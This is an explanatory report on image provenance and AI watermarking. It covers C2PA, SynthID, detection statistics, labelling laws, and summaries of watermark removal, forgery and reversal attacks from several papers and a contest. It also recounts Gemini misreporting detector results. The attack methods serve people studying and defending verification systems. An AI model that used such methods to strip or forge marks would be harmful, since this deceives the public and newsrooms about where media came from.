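Provenance records can put some photographers at risk. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, relays a scenario from WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker records corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass the footage to reporters anonymously. Her distributors require C2PA-enabled software, which asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. Credentials attached to the footage could identify her, even though she never used AI.

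C2PA encourages developers to let users control what a manifest includes, and later signers can blank out assertions in earlier manifests. But the earlier signature and its certificate remain, so a certificate unique to one person or device could still link the file to her. She could remove the manifest, but then the reporters would receive an unsigned file.

Better cryptography can reduce this conflict. Microsoft Research is working on pseudonymous and anonymous ways to sign, and has released a prototype of the most private methods. Apple puts the same signature on every Reference Image, so an outsider can't tell whether two pictures came from one phone. Apple can still revoke a fraudulent picture without exposing the photographer. This suggests that a camera can authenticate a photograph without revealing anyone's identity, at least when one company controls the whole system.

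Access is a harder problem. Apple's feature works only on the main camera of its two newest Pro phones, and iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative' for iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) reports restrictions at launch in China and the EU. Canon's system is for news organisations with professional equipment. Someone who films a police beating on a five-year-old phone can use neither system. Gregory and his colleagues started building their tools about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as false. Witnesses in similar places are still among the least likely to own a signing camera.

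Young and colleagues expect viewers to grow more sceptical of unsigned media as signing spreads. This would be partly rational but still unfair, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose 10,000 pictures of an event circulate, 9,500 authentic and 500 fake, and none of the fakes is signed.

| Share of authentic pictures with a signature | Unsigned authentic pictures | Share of unsigned pictures that are fake |
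|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,550 | 5.5% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 9.5% |
| 90% | 950 | 34% |
| 99% | 95 | 84% |

If 10% of authentic pictures are signed, a missing signature is almost worthless as evidence, because it barely raises the probability that a picture is fake above the 5% base rate. If 99% are signed, an unsigned picture is probably fake. But the 95 authentic pictures without a signature would come disproportionately from people with old phones or good reasons to hide, and some of those pictures might be the only record of what happened.

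An operator should estimate the signing rate separately for each source. If an agency signs everything it publishes, the operator should call the agency to check an unsigned picture carrying its name, provided the file hasn't passed through a platform that strips manifests. If a picture comes from a town where hardly anyone owns a phone that signs photos, the missing signature doesn't help determine whether the picture is real, and the interface should show "no provenance information" instead of a warning.

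## Adding watermarks

Taking a screenshot of a picture discards its manifest, so a picture without a manifest may once have had one. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content, and a matching decoder can often still find it after a screenshot. It holds far less than a manifest, typically about a hundred bits, which is enough to identify the company whose tool made the picture but not to list the edits. AI companies mainly use watermarks to label what their own tools produce, so finding one is evidence that AI was involved, but its absence is much harder to interpret.

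### How an encoder hides a mark

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the system that Google DeepMind built to mark all of Google's AI-generated pictures. It consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns a nearly identical copy. The decoder takes any picture and returns a score for how likely it is to carry the mark. The developers train the two together, in essence like this:

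minimise over f and g the average over x and τ of [ L(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + L(g(τ(x)), unmarked) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here f is the encoder, g the decoder, x a picture and L the loss. τ is a random everyday edit, such as a crop or a JPEG save, included so that the networks learn to handle such edits. d measures how different the marked copy looks, and ε limits that difference. The problem closely resembles the search for an adversarial example, except that the classifier, here the decoder, is trained to work with the encoder.

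A stronger mark survives more edits but is easier to see, and a longer message is harder to recover. StegaStamp, an older research scheme, withstood noise and compression very well in DeepMind's tests but left the most visible flaws.

Other schemes add the mark while the picture is being made. A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into a picture step by step, so the developer can choose starting noise that contains a secret pattern. The decoder runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise and checks it for the pattern. Such marks need not reduce picture quality, but the decoder works with only one family of generators. Google preferred to mark finished pictures because it has many generators and wanted one decoder for all of them.

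### Detection as a statistical test

Suppose a mark is a fixed string of 100 bits. The decoder reads 100 bits from every picture, marked or not, and counts how many agree with the string. In an unmarked picture each bit agrees by luck half the time, so the count averages 50, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5. If the operator requires at least t matching bits, the chance of a false alarm is:

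P(t) = [C(100, t) + C(100, t + 1) + … + C(100, 100)] / 2¹⁰⁰

At a threshold of 75 matching bits, five standard deviations above the average for unmarked pictures, about 3 in 10 million unmarked pictures would pass by chance. A marked picture that hasn't been edited might match on 98 bits and pass easily. If an edit lowers the match to 60 bits, the decoder reports no mark. Part of the mark is still there, since 60 is two standard deviations above chance, but thousands of unmarked pictures in every million would match at least as well.

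The last column of the table assumes a rough edit that flips each bit of a marked picture with 30% probability.

| Matching bits required | False alarms per million unmarked pictures | Marked pictures still found after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 28,000 | 99% |
| 65 | 1,800 | 88% |
| 70 | 39 | 55% |
| 75 | 0.3 | 16% |

If a slightly gentler edit flips 20% of the bits, a threshold of 75 finds far more of the marked pictures, about 91%.

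The calculation assumes that the decoder's bits behave like fair coins on unmarked pictures, and Gowal and colleagues note that they usually don't. DeepMind therefore sets its threshold by experiment. It scores a large set of unmarked pictures and gives each new picture a p-value:

p = (1 + number of unmarked test pictures that score at least as high) / (number of test pictures + 1)

With 9,999 test pictures, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 10,000. To support a claim of 3 false alarms in ten million this way, an operator would need more than three million test pictures. The test pictures would also have to resemble those people submit, including logos, pixel art and black-and-white photographs, which standard test sets mostly lack.

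Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version of SynthID for partner companies, against 30 everyday edits at their harshest settings. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it detected 99.72% of the marks, while the next best scheme detected 83.37%. This is strong evidence that the mark survives everyday editing, although DeepMind ran the test itself and included no attacker. A busy service would also need a false alarm rate much lower than 0.1%.

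### The decoder is a classifier too

A learned watermark decoder is vulnerable to adversarial examples, like any other neural network. An attacker who has its parameters can use projected gradient descent to lower its score and hide a watermark, or to raise the score until an unmarked image passes as watermarked. Keeping a key secret doesn't prevent either attack if the attacker has the decoder.

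DeepMind's developers acknowledge that "achieving perfect security is impossible" and aim to make attacks difficult for people who have neither access to the networks nor much computing power. They also expect attackers to train substitute models, as they do against other classifiers. Selling watermarking as a service also helps attackers, because customers can see the same picture with and without the mark.

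An attacker may be able to build a substitute detector without any real watermarks. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Elsahar, Lacatusu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on artificial patterns alone to judge whether a picture looks watermarked. By following the network's gradients, they could remove watermarks or forge them on other pictures, with only one marked picture and no knowledge of the watermarking scheme.

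An attacker can also remove a watermark without attacking the decoder. One approach is to have a second generative model redraw the picture, which keeps what people notice but may lose the faint signal. Another is to write a new mark over the old one. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) points out that embedding a mark and removing one are nearly the same optimisation problem, since both make an invisible change that alters what the decoder reads. In tests of 48 pairings of schemes, applying the same scheme again removed marks added to finished pictures, while applying a different scheme removed marks embedded during generation. Overwriting also complicates ownership disputes, because whoever marks a picture last can plausibly claim to have made it.

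### The argument that strong watermarks are impossible

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that no improvement in technique will stop a determined attacker. They call a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without clearly spoiling the content. A weak watermark resists only a specified list of changes, such as crops and compression. Their theorem rules out strong watermarks under two assumptions:

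- The attacker has a "quality oracle", a program that can tell whether a new version is as good a response to the original prompt as the old one.
- The attacker has a "perturbation oracle", a program that makes small random changes, a fair share of which preserve quality. Repeated changes must also be able to lead from any good version to practically any other within a reasonable number of steps.

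The attack starts with the watermarked output and makes a random change. If the quality oracle scores the result at least as high as the previous version, the attacker keeps it. Otherwise, the attacker discards it and tries again. After enough steps, the output is effectively a random pick from all the good responses to the prompt and no longer depends on the starting point.

The decoder can flag only a tiny share of those responses, because otherwise it would raise too many false alarms on unmarked content. If it wrongly flags one unmarked item in a million, about one attack in a million ends with a flagged item. A secret key makes no difference, because the attacker never uses the decoder.

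Zhang and colleagues tried this attack on text from the language model Llama 2, watermarked with three schemes. The average detection scores, measured in standard deviations above chance, fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. All three ended below 1.645, the usual cut-off for a 5% false alarm rate. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the originals only slightly. The attack also removed two image watermarks.

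The quality assumption looks safe and should become safer, since a model that can produce a good picture can usually judge one. The assumption about random changes is harder to check, because nobody can list all the good pictures for a prompt and check whether small changes connect them. The theorem also guarantees only an equally good output, not the same one. That is enough for a hoaxer who would accept any convincing picture of a politician in hospital, but the limit matters more to someone whose fake has to match a room shown in other photographs, because far fewer pictures would do.

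The result does not apply to weak watermarks, which can still catch people who post a generated picture without trying to hide its origin. Most of SynthID's successes so far appear to be cases like this.

### From a contest to deployed systems

In 2024 the NeurIPS conference held a watermark-removal contest called "Erasing the Invisible", with two tracks of 300 marked pictures each. In the first track, contestants knew which watermarking methods the organisers had used but not the settings, and in the second they knew neither. The winning entry, described in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025), removed 96.3% of the marks in the first track and 95.7% in the second, with little loss of quality. Training the main network for the first track took less than two hours on one graphics processor. *Watermark Overwriting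 Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025), which describes the entry that placed fifth among 65 participants, reports removing the mark from all 150 of its test pictures.

Knowing the watermarking method hardly helped the winners, which suggests that keeping a watermark's design secret does little to protect it. However, the contest used research schemes, and contestants could check their progress up to five times a day.

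There is less evidence on commercial watermarks. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* describes UnMarker, a tool that looks for unusual patterns in how brightness varies across a picture and disrupts them. It succeeded more than half the time against watermarks that included Google's SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature, without knowing where the pictures came from.

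*MarkNull* (2026) reports that eight of nine attacks removed SynthID from all 20 test pictures, while the ninth, a simple pass through an autoencoder, removed it from none. The paper calls itself the first study of removal attacks on a commercial system, but the Waterloo researchers had already tested SynthID.

The perfect scores are somewhat suspect. The researchers had no direct access to Google's decoder, so they asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether each picture had the watermark. Until July 2026, Gemini had a fault that made it repeat the result for the first file in a chat when a user uploaded another. If the researchers checked all 20 pictures from one attack in a single chat, the fault could have produced this pattern of 0% and 100%. They may well have avoided it, but someone should repeat the test on Google's separate detector before anyone relies on the figures.

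The paper's results on research schemes don't depend on Gemini. Across eight of these schemes, its main attack reduced the share of correctly read bits from 99.8% to 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. UnMarker left 92% of the bits readable, so an attack that defeats one watermark may barely affect another. In a test on video, another attack reduced the share to 17%, but a watermark can still be detected at that level. Agreement that low is as unlikely by chance as 83%, and a decoder can recover most of the message by flipping every bit. Operators should therefore test for unusually low agreement as well as unusually high agreement.

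Other claims are harder to assess. In April 2026 a software developer claimed to have found a way to strip SynthID from pictures and insert it into others. Google denied this, and Weatherbed's *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* concluded "Kind of, but not really". Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) has a more favourable title. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a watermark can be hard to break with ordinary editing software and still fail against research code.

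SynthID also has a version for text. Since text has no pixels to adjust, this version slightly changes the probability of each possible next word, and the decoder looks for the resulting pattern (Google DeepMind, 2024). *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* (Omidi, Dong and Wang) proves a weakness in one of the scores used to detect that pattern and reports a black-box attack that breaks the system completely.

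### Forging a mark

Forgery puts a tool's valid watermark on content the tool did not produce. When used to make a genuine photograph appear synthetic, it is a reversal attack. *Reject and Report* (2026) demonstrates this by adding an AI generator's watermark to a real photograph from a US military image library. This is worse for a newsroom than watermark removal, because an editor who finds a mark may stop investigating, while one who finds none still has doubts to pursue.

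The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) distinguishes two ways to forge watermarks hidden in a generator's starting noise. In an imprint attack, the forger transfers the watermark from a marked picture to an existing unmarked one. In a reprompting attack, the forger recovers the marked noise and uses it to generate a different picture. Both work because the watermark is in the noise and isn't tied to what the picture shows. *Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a version that works on real photographs and that non-experts could use.

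Developers have several possible defences against forged marks. DeepMind trains its encoder to make each mark depend on the picture, so that a mark copied to another picture should not work there. It has also explored storing a short fingerprint of every picture its generators make. A photograph with a forged mark would then match no stored fingerprint. Platforms use the same kind of comparison to find known images, and in both cases false matches become more common as the database grows. *Reject and Report* proposes a scheme designed to let the decoder report a forged mark instead of accepting it.

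None of these defences helps if the mark is genuine. SynthID marks pictures that AI has edited as well as those it has generated, so someone can add a valid mark to a real photograph by making a trivial AI edit. The decoder would correctly report the mark, but a reader who concluded that the pictured event was fake would be wrong.

### SynthID's record

Google announced SynthID in August 2023. Some news pages give a later date, including TNW's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, which places the launch at Google's 2025 developer conference. The confusion probably arose because Google gave selected journalists and researchers access to a separate detector that year.

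Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos with SynthID by May 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. That month, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that the company would add SynthID to its images alongside C2PA manifests. OpenAI extended it to audio in July. Google opened the detector to everyone on 7 October 2026, according to Voss (2026), in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*. Rijo gives 6 October, a difference that time zones may explain. The detector recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao.

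The best-known success came in July 2026, when a picture spread on Reddit and X that appeared to show US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes. The picture was believable because he had been in hospital since June and had largely disappeared from public view. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID mark in it, even though people had shared it as screenshots. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) calls the case an unusual real-world demonstration of the technology.

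It has since become less unusual. In September, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact used SynthID to show that a picture of the home secretary wearing a keffiyeh as a headscarf came from OpenAI's tools (*AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online*, 2026). In cases like these, finding a watermark is better evidence than a high score from an ordinary detector because the watermark points to a particular company's tools.

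### Faults in the watermark, the chatbot and the wording

SynthID's failures are less straightforward because a wrong answer can come from the decoder, the chatbot that relays its result, or the wording used to describe that result.

In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. The homeland security secretary had posted the same scene less than an hour earlier, with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* describes what happened when its reporters followed Google's instructions and asked Gemini to check the crying version:

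- The first answer cited SynthID and reported that Google's AI had probably generated or modified the picture.
- The second answer didn't mention SynthID. It called the picture an authentic photograph and described Levy Armstrong as stoic.
- The third answer cited SynthID again and reported that the picture was not made with Google's AI.

The second answer looks like a chatbot fault, because Gemini misdescribed the picture and apparently answered without using the decoder. The first and third answers are harder to explain. Either the decoder gave two different results for the same picture or Gemini misreported one of them. Google couldn't reproduce the first result and never explained the discrepancy, and nobody outside the company had another decoder to check the picture with. The picture was altered, and the White House didn't dispute that, but it remains unclear whether Google's tools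 were involved.

Tests described in *Warning*, Schenk's article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, explain the July fault. Schenk uploaded pairs of files, one AI-generated and one real, to four separate chats, using pictures in some and videos in others. Each time, Gemini gave the second file the first file's result, whichever came first. Several colleagues reproduced the fault with other files. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem, and Schenk confirmed this with his own tests. The mark and the decoder may have been working correctly throughout. This fault doesn't explain the January answers, because the results for the White House picture changed instead of repeating.

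Chatbots also make mistakes about pictures when no watermark is involved. Full Fact (2026) found in August that several of them gave false information about fake content circulating online, sometimes after the charity had published a correction. A verification pipeline should therefore take a watermark result from a decoder, not from a chatbot's description of one.

The October case is still unsettled. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation. The decoder may have found marks that weren't there, which Google concedes can happen in very rare cases. Alternatively, somebody may have used an AI tool for a small correction without the politician knowing. In that case the label would be true but badly misleading, because "made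 or edited" covers everything from an invented scene to a brightened sky.

Better wording would limit the damage. A result could state that the file carries a mark from a named company's tools, but that the mark doesn't show what the tools changed. Full Fact adds a similar caution in its fact-checks, even for videos with marks in both the picture and the sound. An operator who sees a mark on a supposedly real photograph should look for an earlier copy and compare the two before publishing anything.

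### Opening a decoder to the public

The Intercept's reporters got contradictory answers and could not resolve them because Google controlled the only decoder. A public decoder lets journalists repeat a check and lets outsiders find faults, as Full Fact did within weeks of the opening. It also helps attackers, who can use it to check whether they have removed a mark or to guide a query attack.

Google has tried to limit the second use. The portal requires users to sign in, sets daily limits, and bans bulk checking by software in its terms. For pictures, it reports only whether it detected a watermark, without a score. It deletes uploads after checking them but keeps a short fingerprint of each for 24 hours, which might help Google notice someone submitting one variant after another.

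Access limits on watermark detectors, like those on other classifiers, mainly hinder query attacks. They do much less against someone who already has a removal method and only wants to confirm that it worked. If the method succeeds half the time, that person needs two checks on average. For video and audio, the detection portal reveals more, because it shows which segments still carry a mark and need more work.

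The restrictions also affect honest operators, because a platform that receives a million pictures a day cannot build the portal into its pipeline. Since July, OpenAI has offered developers and organisations automated access to its own verification tool. Automated access is far more useful to a platform, but it may also give attackers more answers to learn from. If the two companies' decoders respond to similar signals, Google's limits protect SynthID no better than OpenAI's do.

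A company can improve a decoder at any time, but it cannot change marks already in circulation. If someone finds a lasting way to forge the current mark, a new encoder will protect only new pictures. The company will still need a decoder that recognises the old mark, or it will be unable to identify the 100 billion or more items that carry it.

### What "no watermark found" means

A clean result from Google's portal does little to rule out that a picture was made with AI. Google states on the portal's page that it "is not a general AI detector", and it recognises marks from only four companies. A picture may also come back clean because heavy editing has weakened its mark or because it was generated before the company behind the tool began using SynthID. Coverage has also varied between detection tools. In July, Gemini recognised only marks from Google's own tools, so a picture from ChatGPT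 would have come back clean there even with its SynthID mark intact.

Open models are the largest gap in watermarking. Anyone can run one on their own computer and delete any watermarking step the developer included. A forger who expects a SynthID check doesn't need to defeat the watermark, because they can download an unmarked generator for free.

Suppose an editor receives 1,000 suspicious pictures, half of them fake. If 40% of the fakes come from tools that use SynthID and the decoder finds 95% of those marks, it flags 190 fakes. The other 810 pictures include 310 fakes, so a clean result lowers the chance that a picture is fake from 50% to 38%, too small a drop to justify publishing it. If 90% of the fakes came from tools that add watermarks, the chance would fall to 13%, but only while forgers chose their tools without thinking about watermarks. Almost no careful forgers would use those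 tools, so if the fakes came from them, a clean result would barely change the chance that a picture is fake.

Ziv (2026) worries in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* that such checks create false confidence in whatever passes them. Interface designers can reduce that risk by never presenting a picture as real just because no watermark was found. Gemini made that error in its second answer to The Intercept. OpenAI's tool is more careful and draws no conclusion about whether the company's tools made a picture when it finds neither a manifest nor a watermark.

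## Combining the signals into a verdict

A watermark check that finds nothing only slightly lowers the chance that a picture is fake, but an editor or a platform usually has other results to consider as well. The value of each result depends on how common fakes are among the items checked and on whether the forgers prepared for the check.

### How base rates and attacks change a result

Suppose a platform receives a million uploads a day and 1% of them are fake. Its detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of authentic items. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes and 9,900 of the 990,000 authentic items. Slightly more than half of its flags are wrong, even though it labels 99% of all uploads correctly.

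If attackers cut the catch rate to 30%, true flags fall to 3,000 while false flags stay at 9,900. Both catch rates are plausible. Young and colleagues speculate that proprietary detectors reach about 95% accuracy on known generators when not under attack. The worst attacks they cite push the catch rate below 30%.

The attack lets 6,500 more fakes reach users every day, but it could look like an improvement on a dashboard. Daily flags drop from 19,400 to 12,900, so a review team in which each person handles 300 items a day needs 43 people instead of 65.

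An editor with one disputed clip starts from different odds, because somebody already has a reason to doubt it. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a result:

odds of a fake after the result = odds before × (share of fakes that get this result ÷ share of authentic items that get it)

If the clip is equally likely to be fake or real beforehand, a "real" result from the same detector puts the odds of a fake at 0.05/0.99, or a 5% chance. When the detector is under attack, the odds are 0.70/0.99, or a 41% chance.

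| | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged, of 10,000 | 9,500 | 3,000 |
| Authentic items flagged, of 990,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 49% | 23% |
| Chance that the disputed clip is fake after a "real" result | 5% | 41% |
| Chance that the disputed clip is fake after a "fake" result | 99% | 97% |

The editor rarely knows which column applies. If one forger in five attacks the detector, there is a 15% chance that an item it labels "real" is fake.

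A "fake" result remains fairly reliable under this attack because nobody in the example is trying to make authentic clips look fake. Under the transfer attack by Mavali and colleagues, the commercial detector Hive flagged 84% of fakes and 48% of authentic pictures. At those rates, if a disputed picture were equally likely to be real or fake before testing, it would still have a 36% chance of being real after a "fake" result.

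An editor can combine two results by multiplying their ratios, but only if the checks fail independently. In the earlier example, where 40% of fakes came from tools that add a watermark, finding no watermark multiplies the odds of a fake by 0.62, which would lower the probability from 41% to 30%. But a forger careful enough to attack the detector has probably also chosen a generator that adds no watermark. In that case, the watermark check adds nothing, and the probability stays near 41%.

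### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Young and colleagues instead asked which combinations of results would justify high confidence. They imagined a company that generates media in its own data centre, signs it there with a C2PA manifest, and adds a watermark. The company also stores a perceptual hash of each item, which the researchers call a fingerprint. A validator can use either the watermark or the fingerprint to find a stored copy of the manifest. The researchers then listed what the validator might find after attacks, ordinary edits and server faults.

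The manifest check has three possible results, and the watermark and fingerprint checks have five each, which would make 75 combinations. The list has 60, and most of the missing ones contradict themselves. Twenty of the 60 give high confidence, by two routes:

- The file carries a manifest from a signer on the trust list, and the file's cryptographic hash matches the one in the manifest. This accounts for 16 combinations, because the other two checks no longer affect the result.
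- The manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the decoder reads a watermark that leads to a stored manifest, and the file's hash matches the hash stored there. This accounts for the other four.

On both routes, the certainty comes from the cryptographic hash, and the watermark only helps find the right manifest. The second route therefore works only for exact copies, where an app has deleted the manifest without changing the picture or someone has swapped in a different manifest. A screenshot may leave the watermark readable, but it changes the pixels, so the hash no longer matches and confidence drops to low.

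The five result states have slightly different names in the main text and the appendix of the Microsoft report. These are the appendix's names:

| Result state | Meaning | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media validates | A valid manifest is attached to an exact copy | 16 | High |
| Match | The file is an exact copy, and a watermark led to its manifest | 4 | High |
| Possible match | A fingerprint led to a manifest that seems to fit, and a person must check | 8 | Low or lowest |
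| Media modified | The file has changed, so nobody can vouch for its origin | 10 | Low or lowest |
| Indeterminate | The checks cannot establish where the file came from | 22 | Low, lowest or none |

Only 20 of the 60 combinations reach high confidence, which The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* calls sobering. The combinations are not equally likely, though, so this count is not a success rate. The share of files that validate could range from all, if every file kept its manifest, to almost none, if every platform discarded manifests and compressed the pictures.

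The grading of possible matches also looks inconsistent. In all eight, the fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose cryptographic hash matches the file. The same hash match earns high confidence when a watermark leads to the manifest. Young and colleagues explain that the result depends on how finely the fingerprint distinguishes pictures, but this precision shouldn't matter once the exact hash matches. Perhaps they distrust these cases because an exact copy of a marked file should still carry a working mark, so its absence suggests a fault.

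A more important gap is that the list has no entry for a valid manifest together with a watermark that leads to a different record. A forger could produce that combination by generating a picture with a commercial tool, altering it slightly and getting a camera to sign it. The recommended procedure stops once the manifest validates, so it would never check for the conflicting watermark. Young and colleagues describe their list as illustrative, and it assumes that one secure service both generates and signs the media. An operator that accepts files from strangers should run the watermark check even when the manifest is valid.

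Even high confidence doesn't mean the manifest is accurate. The signer can vouch for its accuracy only if the signer controlled both the generation and the signing. Buchanan's forged phone picture, for example, would have counted as "media validates".

### Reversal attacks

A reversal attack can work even when every component works correctly. Suppose someone wants to discredit a genuine photograph of a police officer beating a protester. In the first attack that Young and colleagues describe, the attacker opens the photograph in an AI image tool and makes a trivial edit, such as erasing a piece of litter. The tool adds its watermark and signs a manifest that accurately records that AI modified part of the picture. The attacker then posts the new file. A platform that reads only the watermark labels the photograph as AI-generated or AI-modified, which gives people who want it to be fake an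 apparently neutral reason to say it is.

Young and colleagues propose that validators show a thumbnail of the picture before the edit and mark the region the tool changed. A viewer who sees that only the litter was removed can ignore the edit. This is a good defence if the tool recorded the region and the manifest reaches the viewer. But an attacker can take a screenshot of the edited picture, which discards the manifest and probably keeps the watermark. A decoder would then detect AI involvement, but the viewer would have none of the details showing that the edit was harmless.

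In a simpler version, the attacker asks an AI tool for a picture that closely resembles a real one. A detector correctly labels the imitation synthetic, and the attacker presents that result as evidence against the original. An editor can avoid this mistake by checking which file the detector tested, for example by comparing hashes. Young and colleagues write that a digital signature on the original is the only trustworthy protection against a claim that a real picture is fake. They suggest that photographers could one day store their manifests in a shared database, where anyone could find the earlier signed version and its date.

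The attack can also run in the other direction, as when a forger uses a stolen certificate to sign a generated picture as a camera photograph. A forger can also make an old disaster look current by changing the date in a real photograph's unsigned metadata. A validator that ignores unsigned metadata will not display the false date.

Visible labels are the easiest to forge, because anyone with a photo editor can paste one onto a genuine picture. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* warns that people who trust such a label may not consult a validation tool. Platforms could compare any visible label with the file's signed record and flag a mismatch, but this won't work for the many files that have no signed record.

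### Why a trusted detector can do more harm

Young and colleagues describe a paradox in which people trust a detector more as it improves, so each fake it misses does more damage. They give no measurements, but an example shows how this effect could outweigh the improvement.

Suppose a newsroom receives 100 fakes and its mediocre detector misses 20 of them. The editors know the detector's weaknesses, so they call the source about nine in ten of the clips it passes, and a call always exposes a fake. The newsroom publishes two fakes. It then buys a detector that misses only five. The editors trust this one more, so they call about only one in five of the clips it passes, and the newsroom publishes four fakes. If forgers learn to cut the new detector's catch rate to 30% and the editors keep calling at the same rate, the detector misses 70 fakes and the newsroom publishes 56.

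A newsroom should decide how often its editors phone to check a clip based on the harm a mistake would do, and keep to that rate when its detector improves. If a clip could start a riot, editors should always phone, whichever detector they use.

### What to show the public

Young and colleagues suggest showing only high-confidence results in public tools and leaving the rest to forensic investigators. Any weaker result a tool does show should look clearly different from a high-confidence one. They concede that most files will have no manifest, readable watermark or matching fingerprint until C2PA is more common. A platform that followed their advice would therefore show nothing for most pictures.

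For many pictures, a blank result is the right outcome. It gives viewers no information, but that is better than a wrong label, which misinforms them with the platform's authority. The rule would also defeat the screenshot version of the litter attack, because the watermark alone would not trigger a label.

But the same rule would have suppressed one of the most useful watermark results so far. The fake picture of Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread as screenshots, so no file hash could have matched, and the rule would have treated the SynthID mark that exposed it as low-confidence evidence. The rule does not distinguish this case from the protest photograph because the technical evidence is the same: a decoder finds a company's mark on a changed file. Distinguishing them requires a person to look for an original photograph, which exists only for the protest.

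A sensible compromise is to treat a social media feed differently from a checking tool. People scrolling through a feed didn't ask for a verdict and will read a label for a second at most, so a platform should show only high-confidence results there. Someone who uploads a picture to a checking tool wants an answer and can read two sentences of explanation, so the tool can report the watermark and its limits.

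Blank results also do harm if viewers start to treat them as a warning. Young and colleagues suggest that tools may eventually need to say when they cannot establish a file's provenance. A tool that people consult directly should already do this, because users could read an empty results page as either a pass or a fault.

The advice also depends on platforms adopting it. The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Microsoft made no binding commitment to follow its own recommendations. Hany Farid, who was not involved in the study, told the magazine that industry-wide adoption would make it "significantly harder" to deceive the public, although skilled individuals and states could still get around the tools.

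### What labelling laws require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that build generative AI systems, to mark the output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated. Deployers, the organisations that publish the output, must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

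The marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. A late amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December (Lewis Silkin, 2026), and Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) reports that this grace period has now ended. A provider that doesn't mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU is still writing common technical standards, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

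A voluntary code of practice fills part of the gap. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, start from the premise that no single technique currently meets the Act's four requirements, which are effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability. Providers that sign the code make several commitments that would help a verification pipeline:

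- They mark images, audio and video with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Fingerprinting is optional and does not suffice alone.
- They offer a free tool that detects their marks, and they set no limit on how many files the media, fact-checkers and researchers can check.
- They state whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or another technique. On request, they supply a signed record of the result with a time-stamp and a hash of the file.
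- They keep old marks readable when they replace a decoder.

A newsroom could archive the signed record with its story and later show exactly which file it checked. The unlimited access spares fact-checkers from daily quotas, but an attacker who took over a fact-checker's account could use it for a query attack. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before a company opens a decoder to the public.

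Fact-checkers still have to submit a picture to each company's tool in turn. According to IPTC (2026), the press standards body, the code requires signatories to fix this by 2 February 2027, either by using a common standard that sends each query to the right decoder or by adding a readable signpost to the content that shows which tool to use. A signpost would save time, but a forger could remove it or perhaps point it at the wrong tool, so an operator shouldn't treat a missing signpost as a clean result.

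The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories to the code by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Midjourney or xAI. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duty, but they must convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

California's AI Transparency Act puts more of the burden on platforms. Young and colleagues described its timetable in January 2026, while lawmakers were still amending it. From August 2026, providers must put a hidden disclosure in everything their systems generate or alter, with details such as the provider's name, the system version and the date. They must also let users add a visible label and give the public a detection tool. From January 2027, large platforms must keep and show provenance data, and sites that host AI models must not knowingly offer a system that leaves out the disclosures.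 The duties on camera makers start a year later.

China has the most prescriptive rules on what platforms must display. Earlier regulations on "deep synthesis" required providers to mark AI content, keep logs and add conspicuous labels where the content might mislead people, and banned removing the labels. Since September 2025, the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have required both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. Platforms must check the metadata and label a file as AI-generated if they find the hidden label, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if they find other traces of AI.

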